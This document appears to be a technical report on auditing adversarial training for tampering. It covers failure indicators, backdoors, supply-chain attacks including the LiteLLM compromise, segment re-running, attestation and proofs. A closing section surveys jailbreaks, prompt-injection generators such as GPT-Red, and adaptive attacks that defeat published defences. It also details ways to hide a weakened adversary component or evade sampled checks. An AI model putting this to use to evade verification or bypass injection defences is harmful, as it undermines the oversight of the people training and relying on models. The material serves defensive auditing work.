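| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero, or the code cannot compute it | Approximate or bypass the part of the model that blocks it |
| Unstable predictions | The loss varies by 10% or more at points very close to the image | Average the gradient over many such points |
| Silent success | An earlier step fooled the model, but the final image does not | Return the best image found |
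| Incomplete optimisation | The best loss is still improving over the last ten steps | Use more steps or larger ones |
| Transfer failure | The attack fools a substitute model but not the real one | Include every part of the real model in the attack |
| Unconstrained failure | The attack fails even with no limit on the change | Use a different loss |

To detect incomplete optimisation, the evaluator records the best loss found up to each step. The indicator triggers if that value changed by at least 1% of its range over the whole attack during the last ten steps. Failure is a particularly clear warning when the attack has no limit on how much it can change the input, because it could in principle replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog.

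Before the main attack, evaluators check for unavailable gradients and unstable predictions on as few as ten images. After it, they check every image for silent success, incomplete optimisation and transfer failure. If the attack still fails and these checks don't explain why, they run the unconstrained attack on another small sample. None of the checks detected a problem when the attack was run on an undefended network (0% robust accuracy) or an ordinary adversarially trained one (48%).

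The indicators can also trigger on models that nobody has tampered with. When Pintor and colleagues ran APGD on six published robust models, unconstrained attacks failed on at least two of the ten images tested for each model, and on all ten for one model. They concluded that these evaluations were unreliable. An auditor who sees such an alarm has reason to try another attack before trusting the measured robustness. The same checks are worth running on the reference attack during training.

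### How many test images the evaluation needs

Robust accuracy measured on a sample of $n$ images has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, where $p$ is the true robust accuracy. When $p$ is 47%, about what Tao and colleagues measured with AutoAttack on soundly trained networks, the standard error is 5 percentage points with 100 images, 1.6 with 1,000 and 0.5 with 10,000.

An audit usually compares a suspect model with a trusted one. In one study, hypocritical perturbations lowered robust accuracy by about 11 points. With 1,000 separate images for each model, the standard error of the difference is 2.2 points, so a drop from 47% to 36% is five standard errors and very unlikely to be chance. About 310 images per model would be enough to detect a drop of this size 80% of the time at the usual 5% significance threshold.

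Small drops need many more images. For true accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$ and independent test sets, the number per model is

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

where 1.96 corresponds to the 5% threshold and 0.84 to the 80% chance of detection, known as the power of the test. A drop from 47% to 45% gives about 9,700 images per model. The CIFAR-10 test set has only 10,000 in total, so two independent sets of that size do not exist.

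Testing both models on the same images solves this and is more sensitive. Images that both models get right, or both get wrong, no longer add noise to the comparison. Only the disagreements matter. If $b$ is the share of images on which only the trusted model resists the attack and $c$ the share on which only the suspect model does, then approximately

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(b+c)}{(b-c)^2}$$

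If $b$ is 6% and $c$ is 4%, the drop is again 2 points, but about 2,000 images are enough. If the models disagreed on 20% of images instead of 10%, the same drop would require twice as many images.

| Images per model | Smallest drop detectable, independent sets | Smallest drop detectable, same images with 10% disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.2 points | 2.8 points |
| 5,000 | 2.8 points | 1.3 points |
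| 10,000 | 2.0 points | 0.9 points |

Published evaluations use widely varying numbers of images. Pintor and colleagues used 100, which was plenty to show a fall from 67% to 9% but too few to reveal a drop of a few points. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* ran AutoAttack on 1,024 images, and Cinà and colleagues used the whole CIFAR-10 test set.

Testing on more images does not remove the variation in accuracy between training runs. If untampered runs of the same method vary with a standard deviation of one percentage point, a suspect model two points below their average is only two standard deviations away, even if the auditor measures its accuracy perfectly. To attribute such a small drop to tampering, the auditor needs several trusted runs and some other evidence, such as a test showing that the suspect adversary increases the loss much less than a reference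 adversary does.

### Backdoors, stronger attacks and unsampled batches

The whole procedure can fail to detect a backdoor with an unknown trigger. For example, Xu and colleagues adversarially trained networks that scored well under PGD but still had working triggers. The reference comparison and the direction ratio might expose a trigger that the adversary component adds, but neither can detect one that comes from augmentation or loss code.

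Robust accuracy is also only as trustworthy as the strongest attack used to measure it. Talluri (2026), in *Auto-ART*, cites an attack called Margin Decomposition that beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models. It deals with a form of gradient masking in which one part of the loss outweighs the rest. If a tampered component left a weakness that only such an attack could find, every check described here could give a normal result. A program that proves robustness mathematically doesn't depend on attacks, but Talluri also cites a study that found bugs in three established programs of this kind.

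The kind of change matters as much as its strength. An auditor learns little about rotations, stickers or changes in colour from an evaluation under the max norm. Talluri describes a benchmark of 16 models and nine attacks at 20 strengths, in which accuracy under the worst attack for each model was lower than random guessing. An organisation that expects such changes in use has to test for them separately.

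Random sampling can also miss brief tampering. Suppose a run has 30 epochs of 383 batches each, and the auditor checks one batch in 50 at random. If the component misbehaves on 1% of all batches, or about 115, the chance of missing every one is $0.98^{115}$, or about 10%. If it misbehaves on only ten, the chance is 82%. Rance and colleagues planted a backdoor through augmentation code with ten manipulated batches. Checking every batch against a ten-step reference would avoid this sampling problem, but it would nearly double the computation needed for PGD-10 training.

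## Verifying the code and the computation

Test results apply only to the version of the adversary component that was tested. Someone could replace that version before the real run or alter it on the training machine, so the auditor also has to verify the code and the computation. This means checking separately whether the code is what the team reviewed, whether that code ran on the stated data, and whether it is a competent adversary, meaning that it finds perturbations close to the worst the budget allows. People easily mistake evidence for one of these for evidence of another, as when they take a valid signature as proof that a package is safe.

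### Hashes and pinned dependencies

A cryptographic hash is a short string that a program computes from a file. With a standard such as SHA-256, any change to the file gives a different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files that share one. Changing a plus to a minus can reverse the direction of PGD's steps. A reviewer skimming hundreds of lines could miss that change, but the file's hash would no longer match the one the team recorded at review.

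The team should hash the adversary component's file and the configuration file, which usually sets the budget, step count and pixel scale. A wrong value in the configuration does as much harm as wrong code. The team should also hash the augmentation, loss and sampling code, the training data, the starting weights and every installed library.

Pinning a dependency means fixing its exact version, preferably with its hash, in a file that the installer has to follow. Without a pin, the installer usually takes the newest version. A container image, which packages a program with everything it needs to run, can be pinned by its digest, a hash of its contents. A tag such as "latest" can later point to a different image. Pinning preserves whatever version the team approved, so it gives no protection if that version was already bad.

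### The LiteLLM compromise

LiteLLM is an open-source Python library and gateway for calling language models from many providers. LiteLLM acknowledges that on 21 October 2026 its own release pipeline "built, signed and published" a malicious version, 1.107.0.

*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the attack to 27 May, when a configuration file in a public repository exposed the master key for an experimental coding-agent platform. Staff soon noticed, overwrote the commit and listed the exposed keys for revocation, but nobody revoked the master key. On 10 October the attacker used it to enter the platform and take a GitHub access token. The token belonged to the organisation owner's account, had unrestricted scope and did not trigger further two-factor checks. The attacker used the token to extract two engineers' tokens by running workflows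 on internal repositories.

LiteLLM keeps its release workflow in a separate repository with strict approval rules. The attacker first tried to get approval for a change that would make the workflow fetch the package from a different repository. When that failed, the attacker used the owner's token to disable the restrictions and push the change. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) reports that the new source was "Berri-AI/litellm", which differs from the real "BerriAI/litellm" by one hyphen.

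Normally an engineer starts a release and a special account, tied to a physical device in the office, approves it. The team had relaxed this rule earlier that week to publish fixes more often, so any engineer could approve a release that another had started. The attacker used one stolen token to start the release and another to approve it. Jensen and Wang point out that the owner's token would have let the attacker remove the rule anyway.

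The package reached PyPI, the public index of Python packages, at about 11:40 UTC, and the container images followed at 11:46. The attacker deleted the records of the release runs a few minutes later. An outside researcher reported the attack at 12:06, PyPI quarantined the package at 13:23, and LiteLLM had removed or replaced the images by 14:20.

Singh (2026), in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*, found three added files. Python loaded two of them whenever a Python program started on the machine, even one that never used LiteLLM. One stole SSH keys, cloud credentials, browser passwords and the keys to language-model services. The other started a background process that repeated the theft every hour, then downloaded and ran new code from the attacker's server. Microsoft's analysis, *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise* by Mandava,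 Govindarajan and colleagues (2026), also describes credential theft through Python's start-up hooks and remote loading of code.

The malware was built to steal credentials, and neither Singh nor the maintainers describe any interference with model training. But the hourly downloads could have delivered any code, so reading the published malware is not enough for an affected team to rule out other changes to its machines.

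An attacker could use the same start-up mechanism against an adversary component. Code that runs when Python starts can replace the PGD function in memory while the attack library's files on disk still match their hashes. An auditor therefore has to hash the whole installed environment, including packages unrelated to training, and check what runs at start-up.

Pinning versions would have protected most users. *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026) lists as affected those who installed the package without a fixed version between 11:39 and 13:23, or who ran one of four container tags, including "latest", before 14:20. Waiting a few days before adopting any new release would also have worked. Another attack followed in November, when attackers hijacked Microsoft's Agent Framework package on PyPI and published two versions in about half an hour (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Microsoft's official Agent Framework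 Python package on PyPI hijacked*).

### What a signature proves

To sign a file, someone applies a private key to its hash. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the holder of the private key signed this exact file.

Signatures would have been more useful against an earlier compromise of LiteLLM, in March 2026. LiteLLM's *Security Update* attributes that compromise to the suspected takeover of a maintainer's PyPI account, which the attacker used to upload malicious packages directly. Those packages would have lacked a signature from the official pipeline, if users had been able to check for one. LiteLLM responded by signing its container images and moving releases into a separate repository. In October, the attacker made the official pipeline build the malicious version, so the signature was genuine.

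LiteLLM then replaced its signing key. Its *Docker Image Security Guide* tells users to trust the old key only on images published before version 1.107.0. Since 15 November, LiteLLM has signed new releases without a stored key. Each release run receives a short-lived certificate that names the release workflow and its branch, and a public log records the signature.

This removes the risk that someone steals a long-lived signing key, but it would probably not have stopped the October attack. The attacker changed the repository that contains the release workflow, so a certificate naming that workflow would still have been valid. A signature shows who or what signed a file and that the file has not changed since, but not that the signer built it from reviewed source code.

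### Tying a package to its source

Singh made the missing comparison, checking the released source archive against the public repository file by file. The archive matched a commit on the main branch except for five edited files. One edit was the line that added the malware to the installed package, and no public commit contained it. The other four were harmless and also appeared in legitimate releases. Such harmless differences are a problem because people stop investigating mismatches if legitimate releases produce them too.

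A reproducible build extends this comparison to the finished package. The developers hold constant everything that could vary, such as timestamps, file order and compiler versions, so that the same source always produces the same file, bit for bit. An outsider can then rebuild the package from reviewed source and compare hashes. A rebuild of version 1.107.0 from the real repository would have lacked the three malicious files.

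A provenance record lists the source, build system and settings used to produce a file. SLSA is a widely used specification for such records, with levels that depend on how hard the records are to forge. The in-toto framework provides a format for signed statements about each step in producing a file, and lets a project specify who may perform it.

After the March compromise, LiteLLM planned to add SLSA records so that users could confirm that a release came from LiteLLM and hadn't been modified afterwards. Version 1.107.0 met both conditions, so a record would have helped only if it named the repository that the workflow fetched the code from, and if users rejected any repository except "BerriAI/litellm". The workflow was in an official repository, so a record that named only the workflow would have looked normal.

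The same tools exist for models and data. The Open Source Security Foundation's model-signing project signs a list of hashes of a model's files. This protects the weights after training but doesn't show how they were produced. In May 2025, the American agency CISA, Britain's NCSC and partner agencies issued guidance that recommends hashes, signatures and provenance tracking for AI data.

A training run needs its own provenance record, with hashes of the code, settings, environment, data and resulting weights. But the training system writes that record. If someone edits a library on the machine, as former colleagues allege happened in the ByteDance case, the record can list the reviewed code even though different code ran.

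### Re-running sampled segments

The most direct way to check a computation is to repeat it. Repeating a whole training run and comparing the final weights doesn't work, because two untampered runs that start from different random weights end with different weights. Even runs with the same seed can differ. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) describes runs with the same base model and seed that were not bit-identical, because the seed does not control variation inside the graphics processor (GPU).

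Short stretches of training are much easier to reproduce. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, propose the following procedure.

1. The trainer divides the run into segments of 50 weight updates. For each one, the trainer saves the weights, optimiser state and augmentation state at the start, the list of images in each batch, and the weights at the end.
2. After each epoch, the trainer combines the hashes of these records into one hash and posts it to a log that nobody can rewrite. The trainer can no longer change the records unnoticed.
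3. The verifier picks segments at random, using randomness that did not exist when the trainer posted the hash.
4. The verifier checks those segments against the posted hash, restores the starting state and repeats the 50 updates.
5. The verifier compares the two end points.

If $w$ is the starting weights, $w'$ the end weights that the trainer recorded and $\hat w$ the end weights from the repeat, the error is

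$$e = \frac{\|\hat w - w'\|}{\|\hat w - w\|}$$

The verifier accepts the run if every sampled segment has an error below a tolerance $\delta$. An error of 1 means the recorded end point is wrong by as much as the segment moved.

Nguyen and colleagues tested this on 1,620 training runs of small networks with up to about 500,000 weights. The verifier re-ran ten segments per run and rejected every run in which the trainer had corrupted the labels or flipped gradient signs, because these changes affected every segment. The study did not include adversarial training, but an adversary component that was weak throughout a run would also affect every segment.

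Occasional cheating is harder to catch. If a share $s$ of the segments is false, $k$ random draws miss them all with probability at most $(1-s)^k$. For ten draws and 10% false segments, this bound is 35%. In the experiments, between 31% and 49% of such runs passed. With 29 draws, the bound falls below 5%. Ten draws would catch a trainer who tampered with a single segment only 1.5–12% of the time. A run of 30 epochs with 383 batches each has about 230 segments, so ten draws would find a single false one about 4% of the time. The ten batches that Rance and colleagues needed to plant a backdoor could all fit in one segment.

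The verifier has to run the reviewed code from a clean installation, because rerunning the tampered code would reproduce the tampered result. Each segment has to begin where the previous one ended, and the last has to end at the released model. Otherwise, a trainer could submit honest segments from one run and release the model from another. Nguyen and colleagues left this continuity check to a later version. They also warn against revealing the draws epoch by epoch, because a trainer who has seen the last draw knows that the rest of the run won't be checked.

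They also tried judging runs by gradient statistics, which requires no saved checkpoints. These statistics revealed strong sign flipping but could not distinguish honest runs from runs in which the trainer had skipped some training and copied earlier statistics into the record. The best of three detectors ranked a false run of this kind as more suspicious than an honest one at most 56% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A log written by the trainer is therefore weak evidence that the training took place.

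Re-running ten segments took less than 1.5 seconds on these small models. The full procedure took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as retraining the model, mostly because the statistical test requires the verifier to train a reference model. An auditor who only re-runs segments can avoid most of that computation.

### Proof-of-learning and the attacks on it

Re-running segments comes from an earlier protocol, *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), which lets someone show they did the work of training a model. The trainer logs checkpoints at regular intervals, together with the data used between them. To save time, a verifier repeats only the largest weight updates in each epoch, on the theory that false records contain unusually large jumps.

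*Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022) describes how attackers can exploit both the tolerance and this selection rule. In one earlier attack, a forger who has a finished model invents a series of checkpoints, each differing from the previous one by less than the tolerance, and then alters the data so that repeating a step barely moves the weights. This worked when checkpoints were 100 steps apart and the tolerance was 0.1. On CIFAR-100, it failed when Fang and colleagues reduced these to 10 steps and 0.01.

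Their attacks work across different settings and need a fraction of the computation that earlier ones did. They also show that a forger who knows that the verifier checks the largest updates can steer it towards chosen ones. They conclude that nobody can design a provably secure version without a better understanding of how deep networks train.

Checking the largest updates seems particularly unsuitable for detecting a tampered adversary component. Weak perturbations usually give a low loss, which tends to produce small updates, so the verifier might check the honest batches and skip the tampered ones. The verifier can avoid this by selecting batches at random after the trainer has committed to the records.

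Proof-of-learning also addresses a different attacker, one who cheats to avoid the computation that training requires, for example after stealing a model. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) mainly considers cheaters who act for economic gain. An insider who weakens an adversary component has no need to save computation, and may be willing to carry out an entire training run to make the record look right.

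### Why GPU calculations leave room for small changes

The tolerance exists because computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the total. In 16-bit arithmetic, 2,048 + 1 rounds back to 2,048, and adding another 1 still gives 2,048. Adding the two 1s first gives 2, and 2,048 + 2 is 2,050. GPUs split long sums among thousands of parallel units. As *Verde* (2025) explains, differences in core count or memory can change the order of the additions.

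*EigenAI* (2026) adds that processor generations round numbers differently and that mathematical libraries may sum numbers in different orders. PyTorch and TensorFlow have settings for deterministic calculation, but these cover only some operations.

Nguyen and colleagues set the tolerance to ten times the largest error in the verifier's own honest segments, with a small minimum. For the convolutional network, which used GPU operations that are not bit-reproducible, the tolerance ranged from 0.05 to 0.84. If tampering changes the direction of a segment's movement but not its length, a tolerance of 0.05 permits a turn of about 3 degrees, and a tolerance of 0.84 permits about 50. In one test, the trainer computed only 35 of a segment's 50 updates, but the segment passed because its error was 0.58 and that verifier's tolerance was 0.65.

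Adversarial training may need an even larger tolerance. PGD uses only the sign of each gradient value, and a rounding difference can flip the sign of a value near zero. With a step size of 2, the two copies of that pixel then differ by 4 brightness levels after one step. Nobody seems to have measured how large these differences become over a 50-update segment, so a team would have to measure them by repeating its own honest segments. Shorter segments help because the differences have less time to grow.

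The variation can also be removed. *DiFR* (2025) notes that a verifier can require exactly equal results from a language model if it runs on fixed hardware with special deterministic code. *Verde* presents a library that fixes the order of additions across different kinds of hardware. *Hawkeye* (2026) reproduces Nvidia GPUs' matrix multiplications bit for bit on an ordinary processor, if the verifier knows which type of GPU did the original calculation. With exact reproduction, the tolerance could be zero, and even a slightly weakened perturbation would show up. But training uses many operations besides matrix multiplication, and all of them would have to be reproduced exactly.

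### What to record for adversarial training

The records that Nguyen and colleagues describe would not be enough to repeat a segment of adversarial training, because the adversary component has settings and random choices of its own. The trainer also needs to record:

- the state of every random number generator, on the CPU and on each GPU, including those used for PGD's random starts, restarts and dropout;
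- the budget, step size, number of steps, loss and pixel scale in force at that point, since some methods change them during the run;
- whether the network is in training or evaluation mode during the attack, and its normalisation statistics, which the attack's extra passes may update;
- any perturbations that the method carries over from one batch or epoch to the next;
- the running average of the weights, the position in the learning-rate schedule and any scaling used for low-precision arithmetic;
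- the GPU type, driver, library versions and determinism settings, and how the job divides each batch among processors.

Saving the random number generator's state takes far less space than saving the random starts. The state takes a few kilobytes at most, while the starts for one batch of 128 CIFAR-10 images take about 1.6 megabytes at 32-bit precision. The starts for all the batches in 30 epochs take about 18 gigabytes.

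The auditor should choose the seeds, or derive them from a public source of randomness after the team has fixed the code. A trainer who chooses the seeds could try many and keep one that gives a batch order useful for an attack. Shumailov and colleagues planted backdoors through batch order alone, and a verifier who repeated their batches in the recorded order would get a perfect match. The verifier should therefore recompute the order from the seed.

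### Attested hardware

Some processors can run a program in a protected area that the machine's owner and administrators cannot read or alter. When the program starts, the processor hashes the loaded software and signs the result with a key that the manufacturer built in. An auditor can compare the hash in this signed statement, called an attestation, with the hash of the reviewed environment. Intel and AMD make server processors with this feature, and Nvidia offers a version for GPUs.

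An attestation is stronger evidence than the training system's own record because someone who only has login access to the machine cannot forge it. Unlike re-running segments, checking an attestation requires no tolerance for numerical differences. But the initial hash covers only what the processor loaded at the start. If the program later reads a configuration file, downloads a library or loads training data, it has to hash these too and include the hashes in the attestation. Otherwise, someone could run the attested code with the adversary's budget set to zero.

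The auditor also has to trust the manufacturer and the people with physical access to the machine. In October 2025, researchers used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract attestation keys from current Intel and AMD servers, in an attack they named TEE.fail. They had to attach a device to the server's memory, which a data-centre employee might be able to do but a remote intruder could not. Attested hardware costs much less than a second training run, since the slowdown comes mainly from encrypting data moving between the CPU and the GPU, but a team may need to rent different machines.

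### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof lets a trainer convince an auditor that a calculation is correct without revealing its private inputs, such as the weights or data. The trainer first publishes a commitment to those inputs, similar to a hash of them. The trainer then expresses the calculation as a large set of equations and proves that the committed values satisfy them. The auditor can check the proof quickly without repeating the calculation or trusting any hardware.

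The trainer has to produce the proof, which still takes too much computation for most training. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that training is much harder to prove than a single use of a model because it runs for a long time, carries its state from step to step and often involves randomness. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kaizen, a system that proves every update, takes about 15 minutes per update for the image network VGG-11. At that rate, proving a run of 30 epochs with 383 updates each would take about 120 days. Adversarial training with PGD-10 requires extra passes, so proving it could take more than three years if proving time grew in proportion.

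Fine-tuning takes less computation to prove when it changes only a small set of added weights. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports that proving each update takes about 17 or 31 seconds, depending on the size of the added set, and up to 38 gigabytes of memory. At 17 seconds each, 10,000 updates would take about two days to prove. An auditor can check the final proof on a laptop in under 0.2 seconds.

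Liang and colleagues scaled their method to models with 13 billion parameters, with a proving time of 131 seconds for the main operations. They call it a "proof of training", but it covers only the finished model's loss on sequences that the auditor chooses, not how the model was trained. An ordinary audit can still use their order of events, in which the trainer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the test data and so cannot adjust the model to the test.

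### Is the code a competent adversary?

If the perturbation budget is in the wrong units for the pixel values, the model will be fragile even if the team reviewed the code, built it reproducibly and ran it on attested hardware, and every segment reproduces exactly. Every hash, signature and proof will still be valid, because the machine did what the reviewed code and settings specified.

If an attacker gets tampered code through review, the hashes and attestations will verify the tampered version, and a more secure pipeline makes that version harder to correct. Ordinary unit tests may not catch the tampering, since tests of loss code have often checked only the shape of the result. Correct code can also stop producing effective attacks during a run, as FGSM does in catastrophic overfitting.

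Known-answer tests and comparisons with a reference attack measure the adversary's competence directly. Verification tools make these tests more useful by tying each result to a hash of the version tested. If an auditor tests version A and an attestation shows that the training run used version A, the result applies to that run.

A proof about the finished model would remove the need to check how the component behaved. *Certified but Private* (2026) uses zero-knowledge proofs to confirm guarantees from CROWN, a method that bounds a network's outputs over a range of inputs. The trainer needed about 45 seconds to produce a proof for a handwritten-digit network with three layers of 20 neurons, which is far smaller than practical image networks.

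| Tool | Is this the reviewed code? | Did it run on the stated data? | Is it a competent adversary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hashes and pinned versions | Yes, for everything hashed | No | No |
| Signature | No, only who signed it | No | No |
| Reproducible build | Yes, for a package and its source | No | No |
| Provenance record | Yes, if someone checks the source it names | Only by the system's own account | No |
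| Re-running segments | No, the verifier must already have it | Yes, for the sampled segments, within the tolerance | No |
| Attested hardware | Yes, for the software it measures | Yes, if it also measures data and settings | No |
| Zero-knowledge proof of training | Yes, if the equations match that code | Yes | No |
| Known-answer tests and reference attacks | No | No | Yes, up to the strength of the reference |

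### Three sets of measures and their costs

The costs below assume a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 for 30 epochs with PGD. The staff times are rough estimates.

At minimum, a second person should review every change to the adversary component, augmentation code, loss code and settings. The team should pin all dependencies by hash, wait several days before adopting new releases, and revoke any exposed key immediately. Before each run, a program outside the pipeline should hash the environment, settings and data and store the hashes where the training account cannot change them. The team should then run known-answer tests on the exact version that was hashed. These checks take a few days to set up and almost no computation, since hashing CIFAR-10 takes seconds.

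A moderate set of checks adds provenance records that the team compares with a fixed list of permitted sources, seeds chosen by the auditor, and re-runs of 29 random segments on a separate machine with a clean installation. The re-runs add about 13% to the computation, or 15 minutes for a two-hour run. They have about a 95% chance of including a bad segment if the attacker tampered with a tenth of the segments, but only about 13% if the attacker tampered with just one. Each saved state takes about 130 megabytes, so the whole run needs about 30 gigabytes of storage. Setting this up could take an engineer several weeks, much of it spent making untampered segments reproducible.

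For a model whose failure could cause serious harm, the team should re-run every segment, use deterministic operations wherever they exist, and train on attested hardware that also measures the data and settings. A separate group should hold the reviewed code and do the re-runs. Re-running every segment at least doubles the computation, and deterministic operations are often slower. But because each segment starts from a saved state, the group can re-run many at once and finish sooner than the original training. Zero-knowledge proofs are too slow to include for now.

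## Applying the checks to language models

Developers train most public language models to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a harmful answer anyway, for example by presenting the request as part of a story. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in something the model reads while working for a user, such as a web page or an email. Adversarial training against these attacks needs an adversary component, as it does for images. This can be a stored set of attack prompts, a second model that writes them, or code that makes small changes to the activations of the model being trained.

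### Three training loops

According to *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026), safety training typically relies on stored prompts, which come from human testers or known jailbreak methods. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes a simple loop of this kind. Each record holds a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. The training code reads a batch, computes a loss that falls as the refusal becomes more likely and the harmful answer less likely, and updates the weights. The prompts stay the same as the model changes, so the loop does not search for the model's current weaknesses.

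The second kind of loop does search for them. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe a model that OpenAI trained to write prompt injections:

1. The pipeline picks a task, a defending model and a goal for the attack, such as deleting a directory.
2. GPT-Red tries attacks on the defender, revises them and submits one.
3. A validity check gives no reward to an attack that breaks the rules, for example by editing something a real attacker couldn't reach.
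4. The pipeline inserts the attack into the task, and the defender continues from there.
5. A program or a grading model decides whether the attack succeeded and whether the defender completed its task.
6. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks in training GPT-5.6.

Latent adversarial training searches among activations, the numbers that pass between a model's layers. Let $f$ be the layers before the change, $g$ the layers after it, $x$ the prompt, $y$ the refusal and $\tilde y$ the harmful answer. For a change $\delta$ at one layer, the component solves

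$$\min_{\|\delta\|_2\le\epsilon} L\big(g(f(x)+\delta),\,\tilde y\big)$$

so it looks for the change that makes the harmful answer most likely. The training code then updates the weights to make the refusal likely despite that change. Sheshadri and colleagues used PGD for the search and changed four layers at once.

The table compares the methods by attack success rate on Llama-3-8B, a small open model. The last column is for refusal training combined with changes to the activations and to the numerical representation of the input words.

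| Attack | Original model | Stored prompts | Stored prompts and internal changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PAIR, in which another model rewrites the request | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilling, in which the attacker writes the start of the answer | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| GCG, which adds an optimised string of characters | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |

Training on stored requests stopped all direct requests from succeeding, but PAIR succeeded more often. That increase may not be real, because Sheshadri and colleagues estimate that in some cases most of the successes their automatic grader recorded were false.

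### Measuring the size of an attack

The norm check works for activation changes, but these have no standard budget like 8/255. Sheshadri and colleagues chose their limits by trial. A change of a given length may be large in one layer and negligible in another, so the log should also record each change's length as a fraction of the activation's length.

The direction ratio carries over too. If $g_a$ is the gradient of the loss on the harmful answer with respect to the activations, the ratio becomes

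$$r = -\frac{\delta\cdot g_a}{\epsilon\,\|g_a\|_2}$$

with a minus sign because a sound component lowers this loss. If someone changed the component's target from the harmful answer to the refusal, the component would make refusing easier. The change would have a normal norm, like a hypocritical perturbation of an image, but the ratio would usually be negative.

Text has no agreed norm for measuring the size of a change. A polite rewording can change every word of a request and keep its meaning, while adding "not" can reverse it. GPT-Red's pipeline instead uses rules, such as limits on length and on which parts of a task the attack may edit. An attacker could also tamper with these rules. For example, a validity check that rejected the strongest attacks would train the generator to avoid them.

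For text attacks, the number of attempts is the closest equivalent to the budget $\epsilon$, and a success rate means little without it, just as robust accuracy means little without $\epsilon$. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), the most robust model, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker could make 150 queries but only 66% at the full query budget.

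### A generator that misses two families

Suppose attacks come in ten families, and the generator writes prompts from eight of them. After training, attacks from those eight succeed 1% of the time, while attacks from the other two still succeed half the time. The training log shows a 1% success rate because it covers only the generator's prompts.

| Test | Success rate |
|---|---|
| The generator's own prompts | 1% |
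| Equal numbers of prompts from all ten families | 10.8% |
| One attempt from each family, where a single success is enough | 77% |

The second figure is $0.8\times1\% + 0.2\times50\%$. The third is $1-0.99^8\times0.5^2$, if the attempts are independent. An attacker who knows which families are missing has a 75% chance of success with two attempts.

An outside test set can also hide the gap. If the two missing families make up only 2% of its prompts, the average success rate is about 2%. Separate results for each family are much more informative, because with 20 prompts from one of the missing families, the chance of seeing no success is about one in a million. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports results by family. Persuasion, for instance, succeeded 0.42% of the time against Fable 5 and 7.63% against Fable 5.1. The study also marks families it did not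 run, so that readers don't mistake them for a measured zero.

However, no list of families is complete. *SALSA* (2026), which trains a generator on a published collection of attacks, acknowledges that the generator can represent only patterns in that collection, and therefore treats its results as a lower bound on a model's vulnerability.

A generator can also stop producing some families of attacks by accident. When Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker against a single defender, it often produced only a narrow class of attacks. Training against many different defenders reduced the problem. As with catastrophic overfitting, an auditor who finds a narrow generator can't assume that someone tampered with it.

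### Does a missing family stay dangerous?

Some studies suggest that models generalise better than in the example, which assumes that training on eight families does nothing for the other two. *ARMOR* (2025) removed three jailbreak strategies from its training data, which made up 20.7% of the strategy-based examples, and retrained its model. The model still resisted those strategies better than two competing methods did. *AttentionSwitch* (2026), a defence that adjusts parts of a model's attention mechanism, rejected 96.44% of attacks when trained only on plain harmful requests and 96.58% when trained on three kinds of attack.

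But results against known attacks are weak evidence of how a defence will perform against an attacker who adapts. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences using gradients, reinforcement learning, automated search and more than 500 human participants. The original papers for most of these defences reported attack success rates near zero, but most of the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time. The researchers checked the successes by hand.

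Three of the 12 defences had trained models on attacks prepared in advance. MetaSecAlign had reported 2% attack success on AgentDojo, a set of tasks for AI agents, and the new search raised this to 96%. Attacks on StruQ and Circuit Breakers succeeded in every case tested. Nasr and colleagues compare these results with image models, where only training that optimises the perturbations inside the training loop has given meaningful robustness.

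He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, argue that defences fail against adaptive attacks because they recognise surface patterns and because the attacks used in training cover too few strategies. On one small model, the success rate of the strongest attack against each defence, averaged across defences, rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. However, they ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on only 40, chosen because they were vulnerable, so the selection may explain part of the rise. Their method rewards the attack generator for using strategies that earlier attacks had not covered, and trains the model to check each action against the user's task. With this method, each of the six adaptive attacks succeeded less than 10% of the time.

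Two other studies tested defended or commercial systems. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) gave an attacker up to 64 attempts on each of 1,024 tasks against seven agents. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tested Progent, a defence that works outside the model.

| Study | Target | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues | MetaSecAlign | 2% | 96% |
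| He and colleagues | Average over several defences | 21.7% | 41.8% |
| *BrowseSafe++* | Seven agents | 0.49–4.00% | 30.66–95.41% |
| *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses* | Progent | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Progent is the exception, but its adaptive test used a single hand-written template. As far as anyone knows, none of these defences had a tampered training component, so the gap between fixed and adaptive results is normal. An attacker could easily use it to hide a weakened generator.

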